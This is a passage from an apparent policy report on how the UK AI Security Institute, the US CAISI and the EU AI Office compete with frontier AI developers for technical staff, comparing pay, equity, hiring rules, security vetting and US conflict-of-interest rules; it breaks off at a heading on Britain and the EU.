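The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, and are converted at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May. The American figures are the pay bands for scientists and engineers in NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) and NIST's San Francisco chart. The AI Office's range comes from Transformer, which took it from job advertisements. The developers' salary figure is a rough floor, based on what OpenAI and Anthropic advertised for research engineers in San Francisco in 2025. Public US visa filings also record developers' wages, but they leave out equity.

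The levels match only approximately. CAISI may also hire few people at the junior rates, because its recent advertisements start one band higher. It offered $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025 (NIST, *Apply on USAJobs*) and 1% more two months later (NIST, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*).

AISI pays about the same as CAISI in dollars. Its reputation for paying well comes from comparisons with the rest of the British civil service. Employers in London tend to pay less than those in San Francisco, so a researcher who already lives in London gives up less by joining AISI than the table suggests.

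### How AISI gets to £145,000

AISI can exceed civil service pay by splitting each salary into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". In 2025 it advertised a Level 3 post, its most junior technical grade, at £65,000 to £75,000 (AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*). The base salary was £35,720 and the allowance was £29,280 to £39,280. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

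The split does matter for pensions. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance, so for that Level 3 post the contribution is

£35,720 × 0.2897 ≈ £10,350.

On the full package it would have been between about £18,800 and £21,700.

AISI has since raised the base salary twice, but it has cut the allowance by the same amounts, so the total hasn't changed. The Level 3 base was £37,150 in the *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, and £39,850 in the *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert, which closed in July. A new Level 3 recruit in September 2026 therefore got the same salary as one in 2025 and about £1,200 more in pension contributions, which together are probably worth less than the 2025 package after inflation.

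| Level | Salary | Base | Allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,540 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,720 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,850 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,610 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,610 |

The allowance nearly doubles the base salary at Level 7. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so a promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 raises only the allowance.

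In its June advertisement, AISI sought researchers for its Model Transparency team who could "poke holes in safety claims". They might review developers' risk assessments and safety cases before deployment, which is the kind of work needed to judge a system card. AISI expected to hire at Level 4, which pays $113,000 to $127,000, with Level 5 possible for exceptional candidates. A research engineer at the company whose safety case is under review could easily earn more than twice the Level 4 salary, before equity.

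### The federal cap

CAISI can't pay anyone a salary above $197,200, a limit that applies to most federal pay scales. The cap has the greatest effect in San Francisco, where NIST adds 46.34% to basic rates to reflect local pay, compared with 33.94% in Washington. San Francisco's top band starts at $184,950, only $12,250 below the cap. If the top of that band were 30% above the bottom, as in ordinary federal grades, it would reach about $240,000.

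The next band down in San Francisco also ends at $197,200, so a promotion from the top of that band brings no raise. NIST's higher pay ceilings for supervisors have no effect there either. A scientist at the cap in Washington would get no raise for moving to San Francisco, although it is more expensive and is where OpenAI and Anthropic recruit.

People who qualify for CAISI's top pay band are hard to replace. Its February 2026 vacancy on USAJOBS required applicants for that band to have designed and led AI evaluation research.

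### Tax in Brussels

The AI Office appears to pay the least of the three, at roughly €46,000 to €101,000, but its staff keep more of their pay. Its contract specialists usually belong to function group IV (FG IV), the highest of the EU's four groups of contract staff. They pay an EU tax on their salaries, at rates rising from 8% to 45%, instead of national income tax. Those who have moved to Belgium for the job usually also get a 16% expatriation allowance.

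If EU deductions take 20% of a $120,000 salary, the official keeps $96,000. If Belgian tax and social contributions take 45% of a private salary, a Belgian company would have to pay about $175,000 to leave its employee with as much. These rates are assumptions, but they suggest that the office's best-paid specialists do not earn far less than their British and American counterparts.

The office still pays much less than the developers. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector, but that for people with AI expertise "they don't compete". András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which give the office little room to offer more to a candidate it particularly wants.

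### How much of the gap is equity

A researcher at a frontier developer might earn $1 million a year, with $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in equity. At CAISI the same person could earn at most $197,200, about $803,000 less. Matching the developer's salary would close only about a quarter of that gap, because the rest is equity.

No government body can offer equity or anything like it, but a dollar of equity is not worth the same as a dollar of salary. Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale or goes public. By then the price may have fallen, or it may have risen several times over, as it has for many people who joined the leading developers early.

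Equity affects the timing of a move as well as its cost. Companies usually hand over shares in stages, often over four years, and people who leave early lose whatever they have not yet received, so leaving costs most soon after a grant. Someone who has already collected and sold a large holding may not much mind a lower government salary. The pay gap therefore deters developers' current staff, whose knowledge of how models are trained is fresh, more than people who made their money some years ago. Conflict-of-interest rules can also deter recruits by forcing them to sell shares or stand aside from decisions.

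### Does the gap widen with seniority?

The pay gap almost certainly widens with seniority. AISI's top salary is 2.2 times its lowest technical salary, and the top of NIST's scale in Washington is 2.3 times the bottom of its junior band. The gap would stay proportional only if developers paid their most senior researchers no more than about 2.3 times what they pay juniors. Transformer's figures rule that out, because a $200 million package is 200 times a $1 million one.

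The largest pay packages are a poor guide to ordinary recruitment, because only a handful of people receive them and a testing body can do without those people. But the pay gap exists at lower levels too. Government pay levels off at about $200,000, roughly when a good researcher's market value starts to rise fastest. A government can compete reasonably well for someone just out of a PhD, who may be comparing it with a university. It competes worst for people with five or ten years' experience, some of whom it needs to judge developers' accounts of how they trained their models.

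### Does pay decide who joins?

Officials and recruiters generally think pay matters a great deal. Kratsios told Congress in July that the testers CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere, FedScoop reported. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that sought-after European experts often moved to the United States for higher pay. She added that others chose London, Paris or Barcelona over Brussels, which has more to do with where people want to live and work than with pay.

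Plenty of people have taken the lower salary anyway, including Irving, Leung and Davies at AISI and Christiano and Burns at CAISI. AISI's September advertisement mentions that recruits would work with former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff.

These cases show that pay is not an absolute barrier, but not how often it deters people, because everyone on the list accepted an offer. There is no record of people who saw the salary and didn't apply, and AISI, CAISI and the AI Office don't appear to publish how many candidates refuse their offers or why. They could easily record each declined offer, the job the candidate took instead, and whether the main reason was money, delay, location or the work itself.

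AISI and CAISI pay about the same, but AISI has more than three times the staff and about eight times the regular annual budget. This suggests, though only weakly, that pay is not the main constraint on their size. Pay is a more plausible explanation for the AI Office's slow growth, but the office also lost candidates because it hired slowly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that some had taken other jobs while they waited for an answer.

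Public bodies also have less of an advantage in recruiting idealists because some developers offer a mission as well as money. Anthropic presents its work as an effort to make AI safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now worries that some new employees join mainly for the pay, according to an Axios report that the Israeli news site Srugim summarised in *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק*. If he is right, money has become more important in recruitment even at a company that once relied on its mission. His remark also implies that many earlier employees did not come mainly for the money, and these are the people a government has the best chance of hiring.

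People also leave for reasons other than pay. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The Financial Times's sources described a punishing schedule for testing unreleased models and fears about how fast the technology was advancing. One former employee said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. Higher salaries would not fix this, though more staff might. The developers' employees complained of the same things, so the stress is not a reason to prefer working for them.

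Pay probably matters a lot to some candidates and little to others, and the average effect is unknown. The best argument for raising it is that when a government needs only a few people with recent frontier experience, it is recruiting from the group that loses the most pay by moving.

### What governments offer instead

AISI promises its technical staff early access to unreleased models from several developers. This appeals to researchers because an employee of one company normally sees only that company's unreleased models. The Model Transparency team, for example, can compare the written reasoning of models from different developers. AISI describes its access to this reasoning as unique.

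It also promises influence over how governments and companies handle AI, opportunities to publish, and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". Staff get at least 25 days' holiday and can work partly from home, whereas NIST says CAISI expects its employees to work in person.

A government can withdraw these benefits more easily than it can cut a salary, and it does not always control them. AISI's access to new models depends on the developers and, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed, on the White House. What CAISI offers scientists has worsened more. Its February vacancy included writing research papers and publicising findings in the duties, and required applicants to have published peer-reviewed work. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. A scientist who accepted a lower salary partly for the chance to publish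 would have ended up with a worse job than the one CAISI advertised.

CAISI jobs are also less attractive when scientists can't publish. Researchers use papers to show their next employer what they can do, so a two-year "tour of duty" without any hurts their job prospects on top of the lower pay. Letting them publish again would cost the government almost nothing and could do more for recruitment than a modest raise.

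### How other regulators raised pay

American bank regulators had a similar problem in the 1980s, when examiners could earn more at the banks they examined. After hundreds of savings and loan associations failed, Congress passed a law in 1989 that freed several regulators from the standard federal pay scale. It also told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's so that they would not poach each other's staff. The regulators could afford higher salaries because banks paid for much of their work through fees and insurance premiums. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, had lost many lawyers and accountants by the time Congress gave it similar freedom in 2002.

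The reform made these agencies better employers than most of the federal government, but not all of them became good regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which the 1989 law created with the same freedom to set pay, supervised Washington Mutual and IndyMac, two of the largest lenders to fail in 2008. Congress then abolished it. Low pay does not obviously explain its failures as a supervisor. Critics thought it was too close to the lenders whose fees funded it.

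Drug regulation is the best-known case of an industry's fees helping to fund its regulator. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval, and in return the agency commits to review deadlines. The FDA used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers, and the typical review time fell from about two years to about one. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the agency's human drugs programme.

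In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, which suggests that the deadlines did some harm. Companies also help negotiate the terms when the law comes up for renewal every five years. Both problems come from the conditions attached to the fees. A legislature could charge AI developers without promising them a deadline or a role in the negotiations.

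The FDA used fees mainly to hire more reviewers, and it needed separate authority to pay them more. Congress granted that authority in 2016, allowing the agency to set pay for scientific and technical experts outside the normal scale, up to the president's salary of $400,000.

The EU already charges large online platforms for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act. The fee covers the Commission's costs and is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income. A profit-based cap would work badly for AI, because a developer that spent all its revenue on computing power would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. A cap based on turnover would avoid this. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions that set the fees for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in place while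 the Commission corrected the mistake.

### What the three bodies could do

AISI already has a special pay arrangement, its technical allowance, and could afford a larger one. Raising the salaries of 20 senior researchers from £145,000 to £300,000 would cost £3.1 million a year, less than 5% of AISI's budget. Civil service rules are a more likely obstacle than cost. Treasury guidance issued in 2018 required a minister to approve salaries of £150,000 or more, which may be why AISI's pay scale stops where it does. Ministers could make an exception for a few posts without new legislation.

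An industry fee would suit AISI less well. It would need an act of Parliament, and AISI depends on companies voluntarily letting it test their models. Charging them would give them a reason to stop, though this objection would be much weaker if Parliament made access compulsory.

CAISI has less money and a firmer salary cap. Federal agencies can pay recruitment bonuses of up to 25% of salary for each year a new employee agrees to serve, for up to four years. For someone at the $197,200 cap, that adds $49,300 a year, for a total of $246,500, just below aSeparate limit of a little over $250,000 on total pay. To pay more, CAISI would generally need Congress to grant it a power like the FDA's. Paying ten people $400,000 each instead of $197,200 would cost about $2 million more, a fifth of CAISI's regular budget. Matching ten $1 million packages would cost about $8 million more, most of that budget.

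CAISI can also avoid the cap by using experts whom other organisations pay. In December 2025 NIST said that the centre would bring in experts as guest researchers and through nonprofits, as well as through federal hiring, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Guest researchers normally stay on the payroll of a university, company or other organisation, so the government gets expertise it couldn't otherwise afford from people who mainly work for someone else.

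Reform would be hardest at the AI Office. Its contract staff are paid under rules that cover all the EU institutions, and only the Parliament and the Council can change them. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 did not include a supervisory fee for model providers, so introducing one would also take legislation. A fee could pay for more specialists, perhaps including the 40 posts whose funding for 2027 is still uncertain, but it would not raise salaries. Within the existing rules, the Commission's best option is probably to recruit its most experienced specialists as temporary agents, a category of EU staff whose grades go considerably higher than FG IV.

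None of these measures would match what a frontier developer can pay, but they don't need to. A salary of $400,000 would close most of the salary gap but not the equity gap. That probably wouldn't attract someone who has just received a large share grant, but it might be enough for someone who has already sold their shares, or who never cared much about getting rich but needs to pay a mortgage in San Francisco.

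## How do hiring rules and security clearance limit recruitment?

Suppose a Brazilian machine-learning researcher working in San Francisco on a visa wants to test frontier models for a government, but has three weeks to answer a job offer from a frontier developer. AISI could hire her, though perhaps not in time. CAISI and the AI Office almost certainly could not put her on their payrolls.

### Applying to AISI

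British civil servants normally get their jobs through "fair and open competition", a rule that stops ministers and officials from giving posts to friends. The Civil Service Commission enforces the rule and can allow exceptions. AISI asked the Commission for help in 2024 because the people it wanted to recruit were used to much faster hiring. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), these candidates expect to start work about a week after applying. That sounds fast even for an AI company and may be true only of the most sought-after recruits.

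The Commission responded with "class approvals", in which it agrees in advance on the kind of role and the method of selection, and AISI can then fill several such roles without asking again. Normally, a department needs the Commission's consent for every exceptional appointment at a senior salary. An older post by the Civil Service Commission, *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, put the threshold at £97,000, which AISI's three highest technical levels would meet. Recruits at those levels have the most experience and probably the most rival offers. In return for class approvals, AISI has to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it appoints. The Commission began with a few roles, allowed more as AISI's reporting improved, and has since extended the approach to other organisations. It gives no hiring times from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much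 time this saved.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments at AISI between April and October 2025, from software engineers to the head of alignment. All 15 are temporary posts of 24 months, probably because fixed-term exceptions of more than two years need the Commission's approval. The head of alignment's term will end around spring 2027 unless AISI extends it.

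Exceptions also weaken a protection against favouritism. Several civil service appointments attracted public attention in 2024, and the Civil Service Commission reviewed how departments had used exceptions that July and August. According to its *Exceptions*, the Commission was largely satisfied but found that some practices needed improvement. AISI's reporting duties and its insistence on technical tests are meant to limit the risk of favouritism.

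The Brazilian researcher would send AISI a CV and a short statement. She would then take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders. At one a week, the assessments and interviews would take three to six weeks. She would probably have to ask the developer for more time, or ask AISI to hurry.

British nationality rules restrict technical hiring less than they first appear to. The law generally bars "aliens" from the civil service, and the Cabinet Office's *Annex A* defines an alien as anyone who is not a British, Commonwealth or Irish citizen or a British protected person. A Brazilian is therefore an alien, but an Indian or a Canadian is not. A department can still employ an alien under a renewable five-year certificate if it can find no suitably qualified British national or if the person has exceptional qualifications.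 The AI Security Institute says it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. It doesn't say which legal route it uses, but it probably relies on these certificates. It applies the ordinary rules to non-technical jobs, so a Brazilian could join as an engineer but not as a strategist.

After an offer, she would need a visa, which usually takes about three weeks from abroad, and the basic check required of every civil servant. *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?*, from the commercial job board Security Cleared Jobs, puts that check at five to ten days. She could start about seven to eleven weeks after applying if nothing went wrong. Only the interviews count against her three-week deadline, since she can turn the developer down as soon as AISI makes a firm offer.

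### Applying to the AI Office

The AI Office's recruitment call for 2027 is open only to EU citizens. EU staff rules let the Commission make exceptions for contract staff, but the call does not include any. Many Brazilians also hold an Italian or Portuguese passport, and a Brazilian engineer with one of these would qualify. Applicants must also have a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. A Brazilian who spoke Portuguese and English would meet this requirement, but an Irish engineer who spoke only English would not.

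She would then have to register in the database of EPSO, the EU's central recruitment office, and separately tell the AI Office by 8 September 2026 that she was interested. If a suitable post fell vacant, the European Commission might invite her to an interview or to EPSO's multiple-choice tests, called CAST, which cover general reasoning as well as the candidate's field. She could pass everything and still get no offer. Since the posts are for 2027, she would start four to 16 months after the deadline if hired.

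The contract would initially last one year and could be extended to a total of six. Six years is long enough to become very good at the work, but a one-year first contract gives candidates little reason to move to Brussels, and the office would eventually have to let the employee go or find them another kind of post.

In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that hiring took several months, and that pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities slowed it further and shrank the pool of candidates. András Baneth, the EU staffing consultant, thought this pressure came from an implicit political wish rather than a fixed requirement. Consistent with his view, the staff rules call for recruitment on the "broadest possible geographical basis" but set no quotas. Balance may make member states more willing to accept the office's decisions, because its staff come from across the Union. But a unit of 37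 that already has several people from one country could pass over another candidate from there, even if she is one of the few Europeans who have trained a large model. Siddhi Pal of Interface told Transformer that there were very few AI experts with European nationality.

### Applying to CAISI

Only US citizens and nationals can take jobs in the competitive service, which covers most ordinary federal posts. In rare cases, agencies may hire non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available, according to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency (*Do I have to be a US citizen to apply?*).

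At the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, even one such case takes a lot of work. The Department of Commerce's *HR Bulletin FY07 071* (2023), whose number suggests that it dates from 2007, sets out these steps:

1. The hiring manager advertises the job and documents the search, the other applicants and the reasons for rejecting each of them.
2. The department's human resources director approves the request.
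3. Its security office assesses the risk and approves it too.
4. OPM gives final approval for an appointment outside the competitive service.

An older guide from another department, *Hiring Noncitizens to Fill Permanent Positions*, warned that approval could take up to 12 months. Under the guide, the job could not involve supervision, planning or policy, so a noncitizen could run tests but not lead a team.

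Efforts to recruit a researcher can fail because of her visa. Congress restricts whom agencies may pay, and the Library of Congress' *Citizenship Requirements for Federal Employment* lists the permitted groups. They include green-card holders seeking citizenship and refugees who have declared that they intend to seek it, but not people on ordinary work visas. Many researchers in San Francisco are foreign, and CAISI's office there can hire hardly any of them.

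An American with the same skills would be easier to hire, but the process would still be slow. In ordinary competitive hiring, an agency advertises the job, rates the applicants, gives preference to military veterans and chooses from the highest-rated group. Hiring took about 100 days on average across the government in 2023. The administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 aims to shorten that time and to select people on tested skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025).

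NIST can shorten the hiring process with a direct-hire authority, which lets it skip rating applicants and applying veterans' preference when candidates are in short supply. It used this authority for CAISI's February vacancy. It can also make fixed-term appointments, which normally last up to four years. The citizenship rule normally still applies in both cases, because the jobs are usually in the competitive service.

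The federal hiring freeze was another obstacle. It began the day Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and he extended it in April and again in July, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Freeze Extended; OPM Deemphasizes Essay Importance in Hiring*. Agencies could not avoid it by offering short contracts, since OPM's *Hiring Freeze Extension FAQs* applied it to civilian appointments of any length. In October Trump replaced it with an order that has no end date, so the restrictions carried over into 2026. FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Changes* reports that a committee that includes political appointees must now approve each vacancy. Jobs tied to national security are exempt, which may be how CAISI could advertise in December and February. If CAISI's technical jobs were not exempt, political appointees had a say in whether it could open them.

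A Brazilian researcher could still work at CAISI as a guest, paid by another employer. But early in 2026 NIST told foreign guests that it would limit their time there. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) described two-year access agreements, with one possible one-year extension, each needing the personal approval of NIST's acting director. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), researchers heard that the limit would apply retroactively, and that reviews would start with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela and end with Australians, Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders. Brazilians would presumably be reviewed between those two groups.

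NIST had put none of this in writing. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) demanded that NIST stop, and on 6 March the acting director told staff by email that there was "no explicit ban" and no fixed time limit. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that some foreign researchers were still leaving, and that NIST had not restored the contracts it had shortened. These reports concern physics laboratories, and none mentions CAISI's guests. Still, anyone who considered coming as a guest that spring would have seen how quickly the terms could change. Arvind Raman, who now runs both NIST and CAISI, told senators in March that he wanted access to the best talent, with safeguards for research security.

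### What clearance is for

A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background check. Testing bodies need some cleared staff because they work with intelligence agencies, as CAISI does. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester may need to know how the weapon works or what a hostile group still lacks. Intelligence about attempts to steal AI models is also likely to be classified.

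Most alignment work doesn't require a security clearance. A reviewer who checks a safety case, looks for deception in a model's reasoning, or measures how often the model recognises a test is using company information, which the company protects with confidentiality agreements. METR read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report under such an agreement. Clearance becomes relevant if the reviewer has to compare the model's behaviour with classified threats, or if the government decides to classify the findings.

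These four levels of UK vetting matter most here. The descriptions come from the UK government's *National security vetting*, and the usual residence requirements come from AISI.

| Level | What it gives access to | Main checks | Usual UK residence | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (BPSS) | Ordinary official information | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | No usual minimum given | None given |
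| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Information or places of interest to terrorists | Adds full criminal record and Security Service records | 2 years or more | 25 days |
| Security Check (SC) | Secret material | Adds credit history | 2 years or more | 25 days |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Top secret material | Adds a full review of finances, a long interview and referees | 10 years or more | 95 days |

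The targets apply to 85% of routine cases and come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), which found that the vetting service was missing them badly. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of DV cases in time. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, told Parliament in April that the service was now meeting its targets, but the government does not publish detailed figures. The service gives applicants no exact timescale, and its *United Kingdom Security Vetting* advises people not to leave their current job until they have the clearance their new one requires. The advice is sensible, but it means a candidate may have to turn down a firm offer without knowing when, or whether, the government job will begin.

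Residence requirements for security clearance most affect the foreigners whom the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) nationality policy allows it to hire. Not every role needs vetting, and AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a technical job advertisement from summer 2026, requires only the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). But it states "a strong preference" for people who could get Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) clearance. A Brazilian researcher, for example, couldn't get CTC clearance until she had lived in Britain for about two years, which is when a 24-month contract would end. She would normally have to wait a decade for Developed Vetting (DV), and ministers can reserve some intelligence-related posts for British nationals.

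The United States has three levels of security clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, with further approvals for especially sensitive intelligence. Non-citizens cannot normally get any of them. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives average waits of 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret across the executive branch in the last quarter of 2025. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 156 and 227 days for contractors. The figures differ because they cover different people, and the executive branch figures are the better guide for someone CAISI would employ directly. All four figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which could well include researchers who have lived or worked in several countries.

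The Council estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can begin work after a preliminary check, though only about half of agencies had supplied data. An evaluator could work on unclassified models and tests during the months before full clearance.

The EU classifies information at four levels, and access to anything from "EU Confidential" upwards requires clearance. The Commission relies on the security authority of the recruit's own country for vetting, so recruits of different nationalities may wait for different lengths of time. Clearance is not among the eligibility conditions for the AI Office's 2027 posts, although some staff may need it later.

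### Spies and lost candidates

Strict vetting guards against a real danger. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury later convicted him. A government testing body would also be an attractive target. AISI sees unreleased models from several companies and knows ways round their safeguards that the developers may not yet have fixed. One disloyal employee could pass on weaknesses in all of those models, which would be much harder for someone at a single company to collect.

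The argument is weaker for model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls, but an evaluator can do many tests through the developer's own systems without holding a copy. The companies hold most of the weights, and their staff do not generally go through government vetting. If the Brazilian researcher takes the developer's offer, she may end up closer to the weights than she would have been at AISI, so rejecting her would not make them safer. Vetting also mostly examines the past, and the British vetting service warns that clearance is no "guarantee of future reliability". A testing body therefore still has to limit what each person can copy and record who opens what.

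There are no public figures on how many candidates these bodies lose to delay, but a simple calculation shows which candidates they are most likely to lose. If a candidate has a probability *q* of taking another job each week, the chance she is still available after *n* weeks is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The weekly probabilities below are invented.

| Weekly chance of taking another job | After 4 weeks (UK SC target) | After 14 weeks (UK DV target) | After 29 weeks (US Top Secret average) |
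|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 89% | 65% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% | 23% | 5% |

With a four-week wait, the body keeps most candidates, whether they have few offers or many. With a 29-week wait, it keeps two in five of those with few offers and almost none of those with many. A long wait therefore lowers both the number and quality of recruits, at least where they cannot start work in the meantime.

This favours strict vetting for a few posts and lighter checks for the rest. People who handle intelligence or keep the list of unfixed vulnerabilities should have high clearance, even if it takes months. A specialist in alignment tests could start after basic checks, with access only to the models she is testing. AISI already works roughly like this, although its preference for applicants who could pass a CTC undoes some of the benefit. The AI Office could do the same and, for a few exceptional people, waive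 its citizenship requirement, as its staff rules already allow. CAISI could hire more green-card holders if the Commerce Department sped up its approval process. To employ the researcher on a work visa, it would need Congress to change the law on whom it may pay.

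## What do conflict-of-interest rules demand of recruits and secondees?

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer for a government testing body may still own shares in the company. Her test results could affect their value, so governments restrict what she can work on, what she can own and who can pay her. The American rules are the most detailed, and breaking them is a crime.

### The American rules

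Section 208 of the federal criminal code covers everyone in the executive branch, including temporary advisers. Under the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), an employee may not take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Her interests include those of her spouse, her young children, and any organisation that employs her or with which she has arranged a future job.

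The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart A* limits the ban to matters with a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, however small the sum. It also counts supervising a colleague's work on a matter as taking part in it, so a team leader can't avoid the ban by giving the test to a junior and checking the results.

This rule allows some ties to a former employer. In one of the regulation's examples, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency checks a waste company that owes him a fixed pension of $500 a month. Section 208 allows this because nothing he finds is likely to stop the company from paying. Shares are different because their value depends on how well the company does.

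An employee who holds shares can comply by selling them, by recusal (standing aside from matters that affect them), or by getting a waiver.

Selling conflicting assets can mean a large tax bill. If the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) certifies that the sale is needed, the employee can postpone the capital gains tax by reinvesting the proceeds in Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. On a gain of $2 million, taxed at the top federal rate of 23.8%, the postponed bill is $476,000. The regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists recruitment as one reason for this relief. Temporary advisers can't use it, nor can recruits who sell before they join.

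To get a waiver, a recruit must fully disclose the interest. The official who appoints her must then decide in writing, before she acts, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. It would be hard for an official to write that honestly about someone whose wealth is mostly shares in one developer.

Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) set the limit at $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter and $25,000 when the matter merely affects it. Even a small stake in a private developer doesn't qualify.

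Section 209 of the same code bars anyone outside the government from paying or topping up a federal employee's salary for government work, so a developer could not make up the difference between CAISI's pay and its own. The section exempts temporary advisers and people who serve without government pay.

Even after selling all her holdings in a former employer, an official should normally stay out of matters in which the company is a party for a year after leaving it, if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. Her agency can still authorise her to take part. The period is two years if the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning she might join the government.

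### One shareholder and five developers

Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares in a private company, Developer A, and joins a federal body that tests models from A, B, C, D and E. She keeps the shares and has no waiver. The rules probably affect more of her work than the testing of A's models.

| Task | May she do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test A's new model | No | The findings could directly affect A's sales |
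| Supervise a colleague who tests it | No | Active supervision counts as taking part |
| Compare all five companies' models | No | A is one of them |
| Write a testing standard for the five | Probably not | It affects a small, identifiable group that includes A |
| Test B's new model | It depends | She must stand aside if the result would predictably help or harm A |
| Advise on a policy for every business that uses AI | Usually | The group is large and diverse |
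| Do basic research on test methods | Usually | Any effect on A is too remote |

The standard is the least obvious case, because it would treat A exactly like its competitors. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, an official with an interest in a meat-packing company cannot work on a rule for meat-packing companies, though she can work on a safety rule for every employer in the country. A standard for five developers is much more like the meat-packing rule. Because CAISI's standards are voluntary, an ethics lawyer might consider their effect speculative, but that argument would be weak if the companies were sure to adopt the standard.

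Drug regulation offers a precedent for testing B's model. OGE's 2002 rule describes an adviser who reviews a new lung cancer drug while owning $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only similar drug. Approval would hurt that company, so the adviser has a conflict, but may take part because the shares are worth less than $25,000. The engineer doesn't qualify for that exemption because her stake is far too large and is in a private company. Whether she may test B's model therefore depends on how directly the result would affect A. A routine test that neither company's customers will hear about probably wouldn't affect A directly, but a finding that could delay B's release might.

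Suppose she would normally spend 40% of her time testing individual models, divided equally among the five companies, and 20% each on comparisons, standards and basic research. Recusal rules out the tests of A (8%), the comparisons (20%) and the standards (20%), or 48% of her work. If her agency's lawyers also rule out tests of A's competitors, she loses 80% and can do only basic research.

Paul Christiano's recusal at CAISI, which covers all model evaluations, is similarly broad.

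### Why private shares are hard to sell

The engineer could do most of her job if she sold her shares, but private companies usually restrict whom their staff can sell to. She would probably have to recuse herself until A next arranged a buyback or a sale to investors.

If she holds options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, she may have only a few months after leaving to use them before they expire. Using them can be expensive, and she cannot easily sell the shares she gets.

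The tax relief may not help her either. The Office of Government Ethics refused a certificate of divestiture to an employee with incentive stock options, a common form of start-up pay (*Certificates of Divestiture and Capital Gains*, 1999). Under the tax law at the time, selling the resulting shares did not produce a capital gain, so there was no capital gains tax to postpone. Today, a recruit's eligibility depends on the kind of equity she has and how long she has held it.

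Developers could make divestment easier by letting staff who leave for government sell their shares at the next opportunity, on the same terms as everyone else. A buyback arranged specially for one recruit could count as a payment that triggers a two-year recusal.

### Britain and the EU

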